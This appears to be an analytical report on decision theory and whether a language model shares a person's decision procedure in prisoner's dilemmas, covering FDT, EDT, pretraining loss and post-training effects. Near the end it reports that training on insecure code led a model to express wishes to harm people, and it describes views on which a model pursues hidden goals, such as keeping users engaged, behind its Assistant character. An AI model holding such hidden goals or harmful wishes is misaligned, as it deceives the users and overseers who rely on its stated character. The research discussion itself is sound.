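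The strongest counterexample is one that no prior desire can explain away. Levinstein and Soares describe an agent who hears a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest and accurate predictor who knows whether the rumour is true sends her a letter only if either the house has no termites and she will pay $1,000 on receiving the letter, or it has termites and she will not pay. An evidential reasoner who receives the letter pays, because she expects to lose $1,000 if she pays and $1,000,000 if she refuses.

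But paying doesn't protect anyone's house. If 1% of houses have termites, agents who always refuse lose $10,000 on average. Agents who always pay lose the same amount to termites, plus an average of $990 to the predictor. The correlation holds even given everything the agent knows, yet she does worse by acting on it. Ahmed has defended EDT against this example. For anyone who rejects his defense, it is a reason to doubt that such a correlation is enough to act on.

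These correlations often describe the reasoner's own uncertainty, because the other agent's choice is already fixed and she hasn't worked out what it is. She has one probability that the other agent cooperates if she cooperates, and another if she defects, but she can check only one of them. If she cooperates, she finds out what the other agent did, but not how good her forecast was for the case where she defects.

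Two people could therefore agree about everything they can observe, forecast it equally well, and still disagree about whether the conditional difference is 0.4 or zero. One would cooperate and the other defect, and experience might never show either to be wrong. Indirect evidence can still narrow the disagreement, because each person applies the same habits of inference to many questions they can check, and a habit that does badly on those deserves less trust here. A functional reasoner has the same problem, since nobody can observe what would have happened if her function had given a different output.

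### The scribe and the stranger

Applying these examples to language models is this report's extrapolation, not a claim made in the works cited above. Past human choices shaped the training text, so a model stands to those choices partly as the scribe stands to the calculator in Paris. If a columnist who recommended cooperating in the prisoner's dilemma had recommended defecting instead, the text would have been different, and the model would have changed very slightly. That is ordinary causation, so even a causal reasoner would count it.

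A woman who faces the model today is in a different position because she chooses after its training. Suppose the scribe wrote down 7336 yesterday, and a new calculator in Tokyo adds 6288 and 1048 for the first time today. Nothing passes from the calculator to the scribe's notebook. But if the sum were different, both the notebook and the calculator would show a different number. The old record therefore depends on a function that the new calculator computes.

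If earlier writers dealt with a dilemma using the same procedure the woman uses now, the text also records that procedure's output, and a functional reasoner can treat that part of the text as depending on how her own reasoning ends. If they used a different procedure, there is no functional link, no matter how often their answers match hers. There is no causal link in either case.

The idea that her reasoning today bears on what writers chose long ago may seem absurd, and *On Functional Decision Theory* uses a similar case to argue against FDT. A man is sure that having children would make him miserable, but he believes his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT had recommended not having children, the man would probably not exist, and he values existing even in misery. So an FDT agent in his position has children. The earlier writers are like the father, so anyone who thinks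 the man should ignore his father's reasoning should also doubt that old texts give the woman a reason to cooperate.

The link also depends on the record covering her dilemma. A notebook of sums doesn't help with a sum that isn't in it, unless the scribe has also learned to add. And people disagree about dilemmas: fourteen of Hofstadter's friends defected and six cooperated, for a variety of reasons. Suppose a model cooperates as often as people in the relevant text do, and 10% of that text (the figure from the fairy tale) comes from people who reason as the woman does. If her reasoning led to cooperating instead of defecting, the model would cooperate 10 percentage points more often. That is a hundred times the difference the million-dollar payoffs require, but Hofstadter's payoffs require at least 33 percentage points.

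An evidential reasoner can treat her own choice as evidence about the model's without sharing a procedure with anyone, as long as she is uncertain how often people cooperate. Suppose that the model cooperates at the same rate as people in general, that the woman thinks of herself as a typical person, and that she initially considers every possible rate equally likely. By Laplace's rule of succession, if she has seen *k* of *n* other people cooperate in this dilemma, she should expect a rate of (*k* + 1)/(*n* + 2). Her own choice is one more observation, so she expects the model to cooperate with probability (*k* + 2)/(*n* + 3) if she cooperates and (*k* + 1)/(*n* + 3) if she defects, a difference of 1/(*n* + 3).

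| Other people's choices she has seen | Conditional difference |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.333 |
| 10 | 0.077 |
| 100 | 0.010 |
| 1,000 | just under 0.001 |

With the million-dollar payoffs, she should cooperate until she has seen about a thousand other people choose. With Hofstadter's payoffs, she should defect from the start, because she would need a difference of 0.44 and has only 0.33. If she has already noticed which way she is inclined, the difference is even smaller. Her reason to cooperate depends entirely on not knowing what other people do, so she can lose it by reading about their choices.

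The FAQ raises the same concern about distant superintelligences that already know everything about us, since from their point of view there may be nothing left to influence. It adds that influence may run only one way. A model trained on a vast number of human choices could learn almost nothing new about the woman from its own choice, even while she learned something about the model from hers.

Reading the record does not remove a functional reasoner's link to it, by the same reasoning that leads Yudkowsky and Soares to hold that an agent should take one box even when she can see that the million is in it. The reasoner needs to know how much of the record came from people who share her procedure, which she can't learn by counting answers.

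## When do two systems run the same decision procedure?

A functional reasoner who interacts with a model needs to know how far it shares her decision procedure, the rules by which she turns beliefs and goals into an action. To find out, she first needs a standard for what counts as sharing one. Possible standards range from some so loose that a list of stored answers would pass to others so strict that only a copy of her brain would.

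### Function, algorithm and physical workings

In *Vision* (1982), the neuroscientist David Marr described three levels for studying an information-processing system. The computational level concerns what the system computes and why. The algorithmic level concerns the steps it takes and how it represents information. The implementation level concerns the physical parts that carry out those steps.

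Each level gives a different standard for calling two systems the same. Suppose two teachers put identical stacks of exam papers into alphabetical order. One inserts each paper into its place among those she has already sorted, while the other sorts small piles and then merges them. They end up with the same stack, so they compute the same function, but they use different algorithms. A computer that sorts by merging piles uses the same algorithm as the second teacher, though its parts don't resemble her hands or brain.

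Officially, FDT requires only that two systems compute the same function, so the calculators that Yudkowsky and Soares describe may differ in design. By this standard, it doesn't matter that the woman has neurons and the model has chips, or that they take different steps, as long as they give the same outputs for the same inputs.

Computing the same function is still a demanding requirement, because a function covers every input, including those nobody has tried. Suppose four payoffs describe a game, each a whole number of dollars from 1 to 100. There are 100 million such games, so two players who choose alike in 1,000 of them have shown agreement on 0.001% of the possible inputs. Now suppose that all 1,000 games had payoffs of $50 or less, and that both players weigh such payoffs in the same way. If any payoff is larger, one player still weighs them as before, but the other suspects a trick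 and defects. To tell the players apart, someone would have to test larger payoffs or examine how each player reaches her answers. Internal workings therefore matter even if two systems only need to compute the same function, because they determine what a system will do on untested inputs.

### A machine that looks up its answers

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block described an extreme case, a machine that holds a sensible typed conversation for an hour without reasoning. Its programmers first list every conversation of that length in which one party's replies are sensible. Each time a judge types a line, the machine finds a listed conversation that matches everything typed so far and types the next reply from it. Nobody could build so long a list in practice, but Block's argument requires only that it be possible in principle. He concluded that the machine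 has the intelligence of a toaster, because all the good sense in its replies came from the programmers.

A similar machine could play dilemmas by storing the woman's answer to each of the 100 million games. It would always answer as she would, so judged by its inputs and outputs, it computes the same function she does. But whether she has a reason to cooperate with it depends on how the answers got into the table. If its builders interviewed her, the table is like the scribe's notebook, and different reasoning on her part would have put different answers into it. If they filled it by flipping coins and happened to match her answers by extraordinary luck, the table would be the same however she reasoned.

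Matching outputs on every input is therefore not enough for two systems to run the same decision procedure. FDT also cannot treat a function as a bare list of inputs and outputs, because changing one entry produces a different list. An agent who asks what would follow if her function gave a different output must identify the function in some other way, presumably by its rules. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a decision function as "a collection of rules and methods", and *Cheating Death in Damascus* refers to a decision algorithm. FDT seems to need a standard between Marr's top two levels, under which two systems follow the same rules but can differ somewhat in how they carry them out.

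### The calculator with reversed minus signs

The philosopher William MacAskill doubts that there is any fact about which rules a physical system follows. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, he imagines a calculator from a foreign country that is just like ours except that it shows a minus sign whenever ours doesn't, and omits it whenever ours does. For 2 + 2, ours shows 4 and the foreign one shows −4. If the minus sign means the same thing there as here, the foreign calculator works out the sum and then flips its sign. If people there use the sign to mark positive numbers, the two calculators do the same thing in different notation. MacAskill thinks nothing in the machines themselves settles which description is right.

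He adds that most accounts of physical computation make the problem worse. They usually count a process as running an algorithm if some mapping pairs its physical states with the algorithm's steps. Many such mappings exist, so one process counts as running many algorithms. A predictor's simulation runs the agent's algorithm under one mapping but not under another. And if some part of the US economy happened to mirror FDT's calculations, an FDT agent would have to imagine the economy changing along with her choice.

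Defenders of FDT answer that how people read a display cannot change what the device does. On their view, the two calculators compute different functions, but the foreign one does so by computing the ordinary sum and then adding a minus sign. If 2 + 2 came to 5, ours would show 5 and the foreign one −5, so the shared subfunction is enough to link them. Someone could equally say that our calculator works out the foreign answer and drops the sign, but this makes no difference, because an observer could still infer either display from the other.

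This reply handles the minus sign well. If a player reasons exactly as the woman does and then does the opposite, then with the million-dollar payoffs she would get nothing by cooperating and $1,001,000 by defecting, so she should defect. She only needs to know which of the player's acts goes with which of her conclusions, not whether the player "really" runs her algorithm. Her payoff doesn't depend on the choice of notation.

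The reply works less well against the economy example. If any mapping will do, someone can pair a calculator's answers with the positions of raindrops on a window after both have appeared. It is sensible to require that the mapping be short, be fixed in advance and work for new inputs. Nobody can use raindrops to do a sum, because she would need the answer before she could write the mapping, whereas the foreign calculator would do the sum for her. This requirement rules out the absurd cases, but there is no sharp limit on how long a mapping can be before it does the computing itself.

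The reply is also too broad. Nearly any two competent players share a subfunction, since both can work out that $1,001,000 is $1,000 more than $1,000,000. Sharing that subfunction gives the woman no reason to cooperate, because she isn't deciding the result of the subtraction. To give her a reason, the shared part must include the step where she decides what to do, and the other player's act must follow from that step.

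A commenter on MacAskill's essay replied that indeterminacy troubles other decision theories too. Evidential decision theory, for instance, has serious problems with agents that are computer programs and can prove too much about their own actions. That is a fair point about theories in general, but it helps less in the woman's case, since an evidential reasoner doesn't need to know which algorithm the model runs.

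### Does "the same algorithm" have a sharp meaning?

MacAskill's puzzle starts from physical objects, but the same difficulty arises when both programs are written out in full. The logician Richard Shore once asked for a precise definition of when two programs express the same algorithm, rather than merely compute the same function. Blass, Dershowitz and Gurevich (2008) argue in *When are two algorithms the same?* that no such definition exists.

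One of their examples is Euclid's method for finding the largest number that divides two others, such as 48 and 18. The usual version divides and keeps the remainder. Dividing 48 by 18 leaves 12, dividing 18 by 12 leaves 6, and 6 divides 12 exactly, so the answer is 6. Euclid's own version subtracts the smaller number from the larger until the two are equal, which takes four subtractions here. Another variant uses the distance to the nearest multiple. The multiple of 18 nearest to 48 is 54, which is 6 away, and 6 divides 18 exactly, so this variant reaches the answer in two divisions and never produces the 12. Most mathematicians would call all of these the Euclidean algorithm. However, a child who can subtract but not divide can follow only Euclid's version, and on a very simple computer that divides by repeated subtraction, the difference between subtracting and dividing disappears.

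Blass and colleagues conclude that the answer depends on a person's purpose. Someone running a program cares about its speed and memory use, while a mathematician using it in a proof cares about the idea behind it. This is less damaging to FDT than it may seem, because a player in a dilemma has a definite purpose, which is to find out whether the other player's choice would have been different if her own reasoning had ended differently. For that purpose, she can ignore speed, memory and notation.

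Fixing the purpose still doesn't produce a sharp line. Another of their examples applies directly to Block's machine. One program reaches a verdict by asking yes-or-no questions, with each answer determining the next question. It has 63 questions but uses only six in any run. A second program looks up all 63 answers at once and finds the verdict in a table with a row for every combination, about nine billion billion in all. A series of programs connects the two. Each looks up the first *k* answers together, uses a smaller table for those, and asks the remaining questions one at a time. The series runs from the first program, at *k* = 1, to the second, at *k* = 63. Neighbouring programs seem to differ only in bookkeeping, so nobody can say at what point working out an answer turns into looking it up.

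All 63 programs give the same verdict on every input, so a theory that requires only a shared function can treat them alike. A theory that also requires shared rules, as FDT seems to, inherits some of this vagueness.

Precise definitions exist for narrow settings. For functional programs, which compute by evaluating expressions, *Execution traces and reduction sequences* (2023) defines an algorithm as a set of execution traces, the step-by-step records of its runs. Under this definition, two differently written programs that both return a true-or-false input unchanged express the same algorithm. But nobody has a complete trace of a person deliberating, so we can't yet apply the definition to the woman.

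### Changing one agent's source code

Another reply on FDT's behalf does not depend on whether two systems run the same decision procedure. In this reply, a designer who is about to write an agent's program asks which correlations between the agent's act and the other party's behaviour would hold whatever program she wrote. If she gives a blue-eyed agent a program that takes one box, a predictor who looks only at eye colour still expects him to take both, so the correlation breaks. A predictor who reads the program would notice the change, as would one who had watched the agent make a hundred similar choices, all made with the new program.

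This test has two advantages. It counts some predictors whose algorithms are nothing like the agent's, the kind MacAskill thinks FDT wrongly ignores. It also concerns ordinary causes, so engineers can run it on software by replacing the program and watching what happens.

But this test gives the wrong answer about twins, the case that FDT handles best. Reprogramming the calculator in Paris doesn't change how the one in Tokyo adds, and rewriting one twin's way of reasoning doesn't change what the other chooses. The test finds a link between twins only if the designer rewrites both at once. To do that, she would have to know which systems count as copies of the agent, and the test was supposed to make that question unnecessary. The test also finds no link between the woman and a model that finished training last year, because changing how she reasons today doesn't change the model.

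In effect, the test applies causal reasoning to the choice of a program instead of an act. MacAskill recommends a similar approach, which keeps causal decision theory but uses it to judge characters and rules as well as acts. Defecting can then be the right act even though a cooperator is the right sort of person to be. Being a cooperator can benefit someone, for instance, because other people can tell what sort of person she is or because she will face many more dilemmas. A woman who meets a model once, when it knows nothing about her, gets neither benefit.

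Neither reply gives FDT a general account of when two systems run the same decision procedure. The subfunction reply comes closer to what the theory needs, because it allows a link between systems that have no causal contact. But it works only after someone has specified which subfunction matters and how the other player's act follows from it.

### The same function with different goals

A decision function takes both beliefs and goals as input. Two agents can therefore run the same function and still choose differently if their beliefs or goals differ, just as identical calculators show different numbers for different sums.

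Suppose the woman wants only money for herself, and a model runs the same decision function but values her winnings as much as its own. With the million-dollar payoffs, the model compares these totals:

| | Woman cooperates | Woman defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Model cooperates** | $2,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| **Model defects** | $1,001,000 | $2,000 |

The model does better by cooperating whatever she does, so it cooperates. She can defect and collect $1,001,000. Sharing the function gives her no reason to cooperate, because the function's output for the model's goals doesn't depend on its output for hers.

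Wolfgang Schwarz's *On Functional Decision Theory* proposes an alternative to functional decision theory. A designer who wants agents that cooperate with their twins can build causal reasoners who care what happens to others. A generous causal reasoner and a selfish functional reasoner may both cooperate with a twin, so we can't tell from cooperation alone which procedure an agent follows.

If every difference in input broke the link between two agents' outputs, however, the argument for cooperating would almost never apply. Even perfect twins differ in some of their beliefs, since one may sit in a red room and the other in a blue one. Likewise, the woman believes she faces a model, while the model believes it faces a person. The argument therefore depends again on what an agent holds fixed when she supposes a different output. If FDT's outputs for other problems stay the same, the colour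 of the room is enough to break the link between the twins. If those outputs change too, Schwarz warns, FDT will sometimes recommend an act because of the advantages of a different act in a different kind of problem.

A partial solution is to look at what the reasoning uses. Suppose the twin in the red room reasons her way to cooperation without relying on the colour. Her argument would be just as good with "blue" in place of "red", so it leads the twin in the blue room to cooperate too. The same kind of replacement works for some differences in goals. If the woman wants dollars for herself and the model wants dollars for a charity, each faces the same four payoffs in its own terms. An argument that uses only those payoffs, and the fact that the other player faces them too, applies to both. The replacement fails for the generous model, because the woman's argument relies on each player caring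 only about its own payoff.

It can even be unclear whether two goals are the same. Twins who both want "money for me" describe their goal in the same words, but each wants the money in a different account. A commenter on MacAskill's essay points out that updateless decision theory, a close relative of FDT, ranks whole histories of the world without marking which person in them is "me". It therefore makes an agent care about her copies, and the commenter thinks it cannot represent ordinary selfishness. People may well be selfish in this ordinary way. A model could be too, or it could have goals that refer to nobody in particular, and its designers may not know which.

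### Sharing part of a procedure

A person and a model could run the same decision procedure even though they are unlikely to share everything else. In *Notes on can you control the past*, Soares writes that he, as a whole person, exists in only one place, but his decision algorithm for a simple problem could well run elsewhere. Yudkowsky and Soares hold that an imperfect model of an agent weakens the dependence between the two without removing it. Neither work gives a way to measure how much dependence remains.

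Soares also compares two people with calculators. One checks whether 7 divides 1331 before making a bet, and the other checks whether 1331 is prime. Testing for primes by trying small divisors includes dividing by 7, so the two procedures can share a step. If, impossibly, 7 did divide 1331, the first person would get a different answer, but the second would still find that 1331 isn't prime, because it is 11 × 11 × 11. With 1327, which is prime, a different result from the shared step would change both answers. A shared step can therefore link the answers of two procedures on one input and not on another.

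How often the component decides the outcome also matters. Suppose the woman and a model share the step from "the other player may reason as I do" to a decision. In each, this step settles 60% of choices, and unrelated habits settle the rest, with cooperation and defection equally likely. If the step favours cooperation, the model cooperates with probability 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5, or 0.8. If it favours defection, the model cooperates with probability 0.2.

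With Hofstadter's payoffs, what she should do depends on whether she knows what determines her choice. If she knows it is the shared step, she expects $2.40 from cooperating and $1.80 from defecting. If she can't tell whether the step or a habit determines her choice, and thinks the step equally likely to favour either act, her choice is weaker evidence about what the model will do. The model then cooperates with probability 0.68 if she does and 0.32 if she doesn't, as with the two players who each approximate an ideal theory. She expects $2.04 from cooperating and $2.28 from defecting, so she should defect. The difference between the two probabilities is 0.36, or 0.6 × 0.6, because a habit in either player can break the link between their choices.

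Anyone who claims that a person and a model partly share a procedure should therefore state which inputs the claim covers, which component the two share, and how often that component decides the outcome in each. For example, the claim might be that in one-off dilemmas between strangers with symmetric payoffs, the step described above settles 30% of the model's choices. That would be far more than is needed with the million-dollar payoffs, but less than one third, the minimum needed with Hofstadter's payoffs.

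An experimenter could test part of this claim by keeping the payoffs the same and telling the model that the other player will flip a coin. If the step had been favouring cooperation and now favours defection, the model should cooperate about 30 percentage points less often. If its cooperation rate doesn't change, either the step plays no part in those dilemmas or it was never favouring cooperation. If the rate falls, people's rate should fall under the same change for the same reason. The experimenter would still have to rule out that the model had merely learned that people defect when a dilemma mentions a coin.

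## What does training on human text reward a model for computing?

In pretraining, a language model is trained only to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. In an example from *Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention* (2026), a good model that reads "The Earth revolves around the" gives "sun" a high probability and unrelated words much lower ones. This training rewards any internal process that predicts well, whether or not people reason that way.

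### The loss and its best answer

At each point in a text, the model gives every possible next token a probability *q*, based on the tokens so far. The training program then checks which token the writer actually used and penalises the model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave that token. Over a text with *T* predictions, the average penalty, or loss, is:

loss = −(1/*T*) × Σ ln *q*(next token | all earlier tokens)

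The loss is 0.01 for a token that the model gave a 99% probability, and 4.6 for one that it gave a 1% probability. Training repeatedly adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its outputs, to reduce the loss over an enormous amount of text.

Suppose a story puts two strangers in a one-off prisoner's dilemma and breaks off just before the heroine chooses. Of all the writers who could have written the story up to that point, 60% would have her cooperate and 40% would have her defect. The model's loss on the next word depends on the probability it gives to "cooperate":

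| Probability given to "cooperate" | Loss if the writer wrote "cooperate" | Loss if the writer wrote "defect" | Average over writers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| 60% | 0.511 | 0.916 | 0.673 |
| 90% | 0.105 | 2.303 | 0.984 |
| 100% | 0 | infinite | infinite |

The average loss, −0.6 ln *q* − 0.4 ln(1 − *q*), is lowest at *q* = 0.6, the only point where 0.6/*q* equals 0.4/(1 − *q*) and the slope is zero. With any number of possible continuations, the average loss is lowest when the model's probabilities equal the true frequencies, because the loss is the sum of two parts. One comes from the variety among the writers, and the model can't reduce it. The other measures the gap between the model's probabilities and the true frequencies. It is zero when they are the same and positive otherwise.

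The best possible predictor averages the probability of each continuation over everyone who could have written the text so far, weighting each person by how likely they are to have written it. *Generalization Bounds for Transformer-Based Next-Token Prediction in a Language Model* (2026) formalizes this idea by modeling each document as two random draws, first a hidden context and then the words, whose probabilities depend on that context.

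### Agreeing with a randomly chosen writer

A perfect predictor that continues the story by sampling will write "cooperate" 60% of the time. It and a randomly chosen writer will both cooperate in 36% of cases (0.6 × 0.6) and both defect in 16% (0.4 × 0.4), so they will agree 52% of the time. A model that gave "cooperate" a probability of 1 would agree more often, 60% of the time, but its loss would be infinite. Prediction training rewards getting the frequencies right rather than agreeing with people as often as possible.

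The predictor cooperates 60% of the time whether the writer cooperates or defects, so the conditional difference is zero. A woman who knew the 60% figure and took the place of that random writer would learn nothing about the model's choice from her own, even though the model had learned everything it could from the text about people like her.

The predictor does better when earlier words reveal something about the writer. Suppose 30% of the cooperating writers, but only 10% of the defecting ones, have already mentioned that the two strangers trust each other. Then 82% of the writers who mention trust will have the heroine cooperate (18 of every 22), compared with 54% of the others (42 of every 78). A perfect predictor uses whichever figure applies, and its agreement with a random writer rises to about 55%. But the conditional difference within each kind of story is still zero, as it was for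 the easy and hard dilemmas.

Arithmetic is different because writers agree. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives the example of a model that reads "What is 347 × 28?" and the start of a worked solution. Almost every careful writer will arrive at 9,716, so a model that has learned to multiply will predict well, even on products it has never seen. Hofstadter hoped for this kind of agreement in the dilemma, but his friends split 14 to 6. A model trained to predict people like them would be rewarded for reproducing their disagreement by defecting 70% of the time, rather than for resolving it.

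### What finite text leaves open

Training cannot cover every possible context. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁹⁴ different twenty-token passages. The loss measures a model's predictions only on the training text, so two models can have the same loss and still give different answers elsewhere. Those answers depend on the network's design, its starting parameters and the way training adjusts them.

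This matters most for dilemmas that people have never faced. For example, a prompt might tell a model that it is playing against an exact copy of itself. People have described such games in philosophy papers and science fiction, but none of them was a language model with a copy. One model might continue the prompt as a philosopher writing about twins would, and another as a person facing a stranger would, even if both have the same loss on ordinary text. The right prediction is also unclear, because it should average over the people who might have written the text, and almost nobody was in a position to write it.

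Even perfect predictions on every passage would not determine what happens inside the network. *Predictive Latents for Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) shows, for a simplified setting, that the data determine the internal state a predictor needs only up to an invertible change. A network can encode the same information differently and reverse the encoding when it produces its output. As with the calculator with reversed minus signs, this difference matters little because either encoding can be translated into the other. It would matter more if two networks reached the same predictions by different kinds of reasoning.

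### Why behaviour does not reveal goals

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that an observer who could see everything a person would do in every situation still could not work out what the person wants. They describe a person by a reward function, which gives a value to each act in each situation, and a planner, which turns any reward function into a policy, a complete rule for what to do. Any pair of planner and reward function that produces the person's policy counts as an explanation of the person's behaviour.

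Their first theorem has a one-line proof. For any policy and any reward function, there is a planner that ignores the reward function and always returns that policy. So any goals at all are compatible with anything a person does, if she is irrational in the right way. A woman who cooperates in a dilemma could fit any of these descriptions:

| What she wants | How she turns it into an act |
|---|---|
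| Money for herself | She reasons that the other player will choose as she does |
| Money for both players | She picks the act with the best effects |
| Nothing in particular | She cooperates whatever she wants |
| As little money as possible | She acts as though she wanted the opposite |

Armstrong and Mindermann find that preferring the simplest explanation does not help. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation. Once the policy is written down, a planner that ignores all goals takes only a few extra instructions, so it is among the simplest explanations. Reversing both the goals and the planner, as in the last row, also adds very little length. A sensible account of a real person would probably be much longer, because it would have to specify each of her biases in detail, including why irrelevant numbers seem to sway her price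 for chocolate more than her price for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann support this last claim with examples but do not prove it.

Yet people judge each other's goals all the time and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what humans tend to want and what counts as reasonable, and that nobody could learn these assumptions from observation alone. The assumptions quickly rule out the last row of the table, and probably the third. They are much less help in telling the first two rows apart. That distinction matters here because only a player like the one in the first row gives the woman Hofstadter's reason to cooperate.

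Human text contains people's reasons as well as their choices, but stating a reason is also behaviour. The sentence "I cooperated because she thinks as I do" is evidence of how the writer decided only if we assume that people understand their own reasons and report them honestly. Predicting such sentences doesn't require that assumption. A model only has to learn which explanations people write after which choices, whether or not the explanations are true.

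### Is predicting people a different task from being one?

Yudkowsky (2023) argues in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* that predicting a text can be much harder than writing it. Anyone can multiply two large primes and write down the product followed by the primes, but a model that has to predict the primes from the product must factor it. He also imagines an actress who knows someone well enough to foresee their mistakes. She can play that person, mistakes included, without being prone to the same mistakes herself. Because prediction is a different and harder task than being human, Yudkowsky concludes that it "would be surprising" if GPTs (OpenAI's series of language models) ended up thinking as humans do.

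A critic on the same forum accepted that prediction keeps rewarding ability beyond the human level, but rejected the conclusion about thinking. The critic argued that human brains also learn by predicting, since they constantly adjust to reduce errors in predicting their next sensory input. Without limits on resources, that task is as hard as predicting text. People and models differ in the data they predict, their structure and the limits on their computing power. These differences might lead a model to think in a very unhuman way or to converge on human methods.

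The critic's best point is that the way to predict a systematic human mistake with the least computation is often to carry out the process that causes it. Random mistakes can't be predicted, so a model with limited capacity shouldn't try. Hofstadter's friend Chris Morgan chose by flipping a coin, so to predict his choice a model only has to give each option 50%. Another friend, Scott Buresh, estimated how many others would cooperate and then worked out what defecting would earn. To predict his choices in games with new payoffs, a model would do well to do the same.

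Yudkowsky replied that he was arguing against the belief that a model can't become more capable than the people who wrote its training text. He agreed that the tasks people evolved to do are no easier than predicting text if both are done perfectly. A later reviewer, commenting under *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, objected that the title describes what GPTs are, while the argument is only about the task they train on. The reviewer added that a claim about different thinking should depend on whether the task is different, not whether it is harder. That seems right. The primes example shows that some predictions need abilities the writer never used, but we can learn little from it about how a model predicts an ordinary person's choice in an ordinary dilemma.

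Another participant in the discussion suggested an empirical test. A model would forecast the outcome of a news story directly, and then by predicting how a person would reason about the story step by step. If predicting the reasoning gives better forecasts, part of the model's ability comes from repeating steps that people take, and those steps work for the model for the same reason they work for people. If the direct forecasts are better, the model has learned things about news that it did not get by imitating anyone's reasoning. The participant expected each method to do better in some respects, and expected the human steps to become unnecessary only for models far more capable than those that would first transform the economy.

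Training gives a model little reward for learning how people reason about dilemmas in particular. A model that predicted every writer's decision in the 60/40 story would reduce its loss by at most 0.673 on one word, and few texts contain such a story. The reward for learning to follow arguments in general is far larger, because so much of what people write contains arguments. If a model does share a step with the woman, it probably learned that step from many kinds of arguments and applies it to dilemmas too.

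### Simulators and next-token predictors

In 2022, the pseudonymous writer Janus set out a rival to Yudkowsky's view, describing a pretrained model as a simulator. The model determines how a text develops without preferring any outcome, much as the laws of physics determine how a situation develops, and the goals belong to the characters in the text. On a stronger version of this view, the model can predict what a character will decide only by running something like the character's reasoning.

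If the stronger version were true, a model continuing the 60/40 story would sometimes run the woman's own procedure, at least when the story so far suggested a heroine who thinks like her. But a predictor doesn't always need to run what it predicts. Yudkowsky points out that someone who predicts how a flint will chip is not acting like a flint. A commenter defending a moderate position argued that a predictor has to simulate more closely as its predictions become more detailed. By that standard, predicting several paragraphs of a person's deliberation about an unfamiliar dilemma requires much more simulation than predicting a one-word answer to a familiar one, for which a remembered frequency is enough.

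When a model writes out its reasoning before it chooses, the reasoning helps determine the choice, because each sentence the model samples narrows the range of writers who could have produced the text. The model might begin with a 60% chance of cooperating, write that the other player is probably thinking the same thing, and then be almost certain to cooperate.

The dispute over what "next-token predictor" implies continued in 2026. *AI and humanity's long conversation* (2026) describes a geometry proof with a missing symbol. A reader who knows some geometry and has seen the previous page can be nearly certain what the symbol is, so very good prediction, on this account, requires some kind of understanding. *The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated* repeats the argument that predicting a text can be harder than writing it. *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not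 Its Species* argues instead that the phrase confuses the process that shaped a system with what the system does. Evolution shaped human brains for survival and reproduction, but someone doing a sum isn't thinking about either. Prediction likewise shaped a model's internal workings, but they may include ordinary arithmetic.

The essay is a convincing answer to the claim that a predictor cannot really reason, but it doesn't show that a model reasons as people do. If we can't infer what a system computes from the objective that shaped it, we also can't infer that a model decides like a human just because it learned to predict humans.

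### Assistants as characters

Most people use language models that have already been post-trained. Marks and colleagues at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, propose that post-training mainly selects and refines one of the many characters that a model learned to simulate in pretraining, which they call the Assistant. On their account, each training example is evidence about what kind of character would answer that way, much as a mention of trust was evidence about the writer of the story.

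Some surprising results fit this idea. When researchers trained a model to write insecure code in answer to simple coding requests, it also began to express a wish to harm people. When they trained on the same code but changed the requests to ask for insecure code, this broad change did not occur. A person who secretly writes unsafe code is probably careless or malicious, while one who does it on request is merely following instructions. Marks and colleagues admit that they don't know how much of an assistant's behaviour the idea explains, and they describe several possibilities:

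- On the "operating system" view, the model is a neutral simulation engine, and all the goals in its behaviour belong to the Assistant.
- On the "router" view, post-training adds a simple mechanism that chooses which character to simulate, and this mechanism can serve a goal that no character has, such as keeping users engaged.
- On the "shoggoth" view, named after a fictional monster, the model has alien goals of its own and plays the Assistant as an actor plays a part.

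Which of these views is right affects whether an assistant shares a person's decision procedure. If the model is an operating system, the character's reasoning produces the choice, and that reasoning may be quite human. If the model is a shoggoth, the character may reason in the text exactly as the person does while something else makes the choice. Marks and colleagues are unsure which view is right, and they think the evidence so far does little to settle it. Outside their usual chat format, assistants mostly continue text as pretrained models do, and the researchers count this against a strong shoggoth view. They expect post-training on a much larger scale to create more opportunities for goals that don't come from any character.

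### The model's picture of people and its own choices

A model can represent how people decide without deciding that way itself. In a purely pretrained model, the representation and the model's own way of deciding can hardly differ, because its choice in the 60/40 story is its prediction of what a writer would put there. Post-training can make them differ, because it rewards something other than predicting human text.

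Suppose developers score a model's answers in the dilemma and give cooperation one point more than defection. The model's average score then rises steadily with its probability of cooperating, so the best policy is to cooperate 100% of the time, whereas the best policy for predicting text was to cooperate 60% of the time. Developers often also penalise a model for moving away from its pretrained probabilities. If the penalty is 0.5 times the average logarithm of the ratio between the new probabilities and the old ones, the best policy is to cooperate about 92% of the time. Neither reward penalises the model for retaining the information that 60% of writers cooperate, and it can still use that information to forecast what people will do.

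Actual models show signs of the shift. In *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026), people whose partners kept changing cooperated 28.5% of the time, while the model Qwen cooperated in every round. Binz, Akata and colleagues tested the effect much more widely in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026). They collected records of hundreds of psychological experiments with 208,021 participants and measured how much probability models gave to each person's actual responses, using essentially the same loss as pretraining.

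Post-trained models were worse at predicting people than the pretrained models they came from in almost every direct comparison. The average gap was 0.11 standard deviations for models trained to follow instructions and 0.14 for models trained to reason step by step. These gaps are small, but in the Qwen family the gap for instruction-following models grew from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5, even as the pretrained versions improved. Binz and colleagues found that the gap could not be fully explained by post-trained models giving less varied answers. They also gave models facts about each participant, such as age, nationality and education, which barely improved predictions of that person's responses. Such facts about the woman would probably help a model very little in predicting her particular choice.

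Whether further training makes a model more or less human-like depends on what developers reward. When Binz and colleagues tested Centaur, a model further trained on human responses from part of their data, it predicted people's responses better than before that training, even on new tasks. *Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?* (2026) similarly reports that training a model directly on answers people wrote made its own answers more human-like, while training it to produce answers people prefer did not, and sometimes made them less so.

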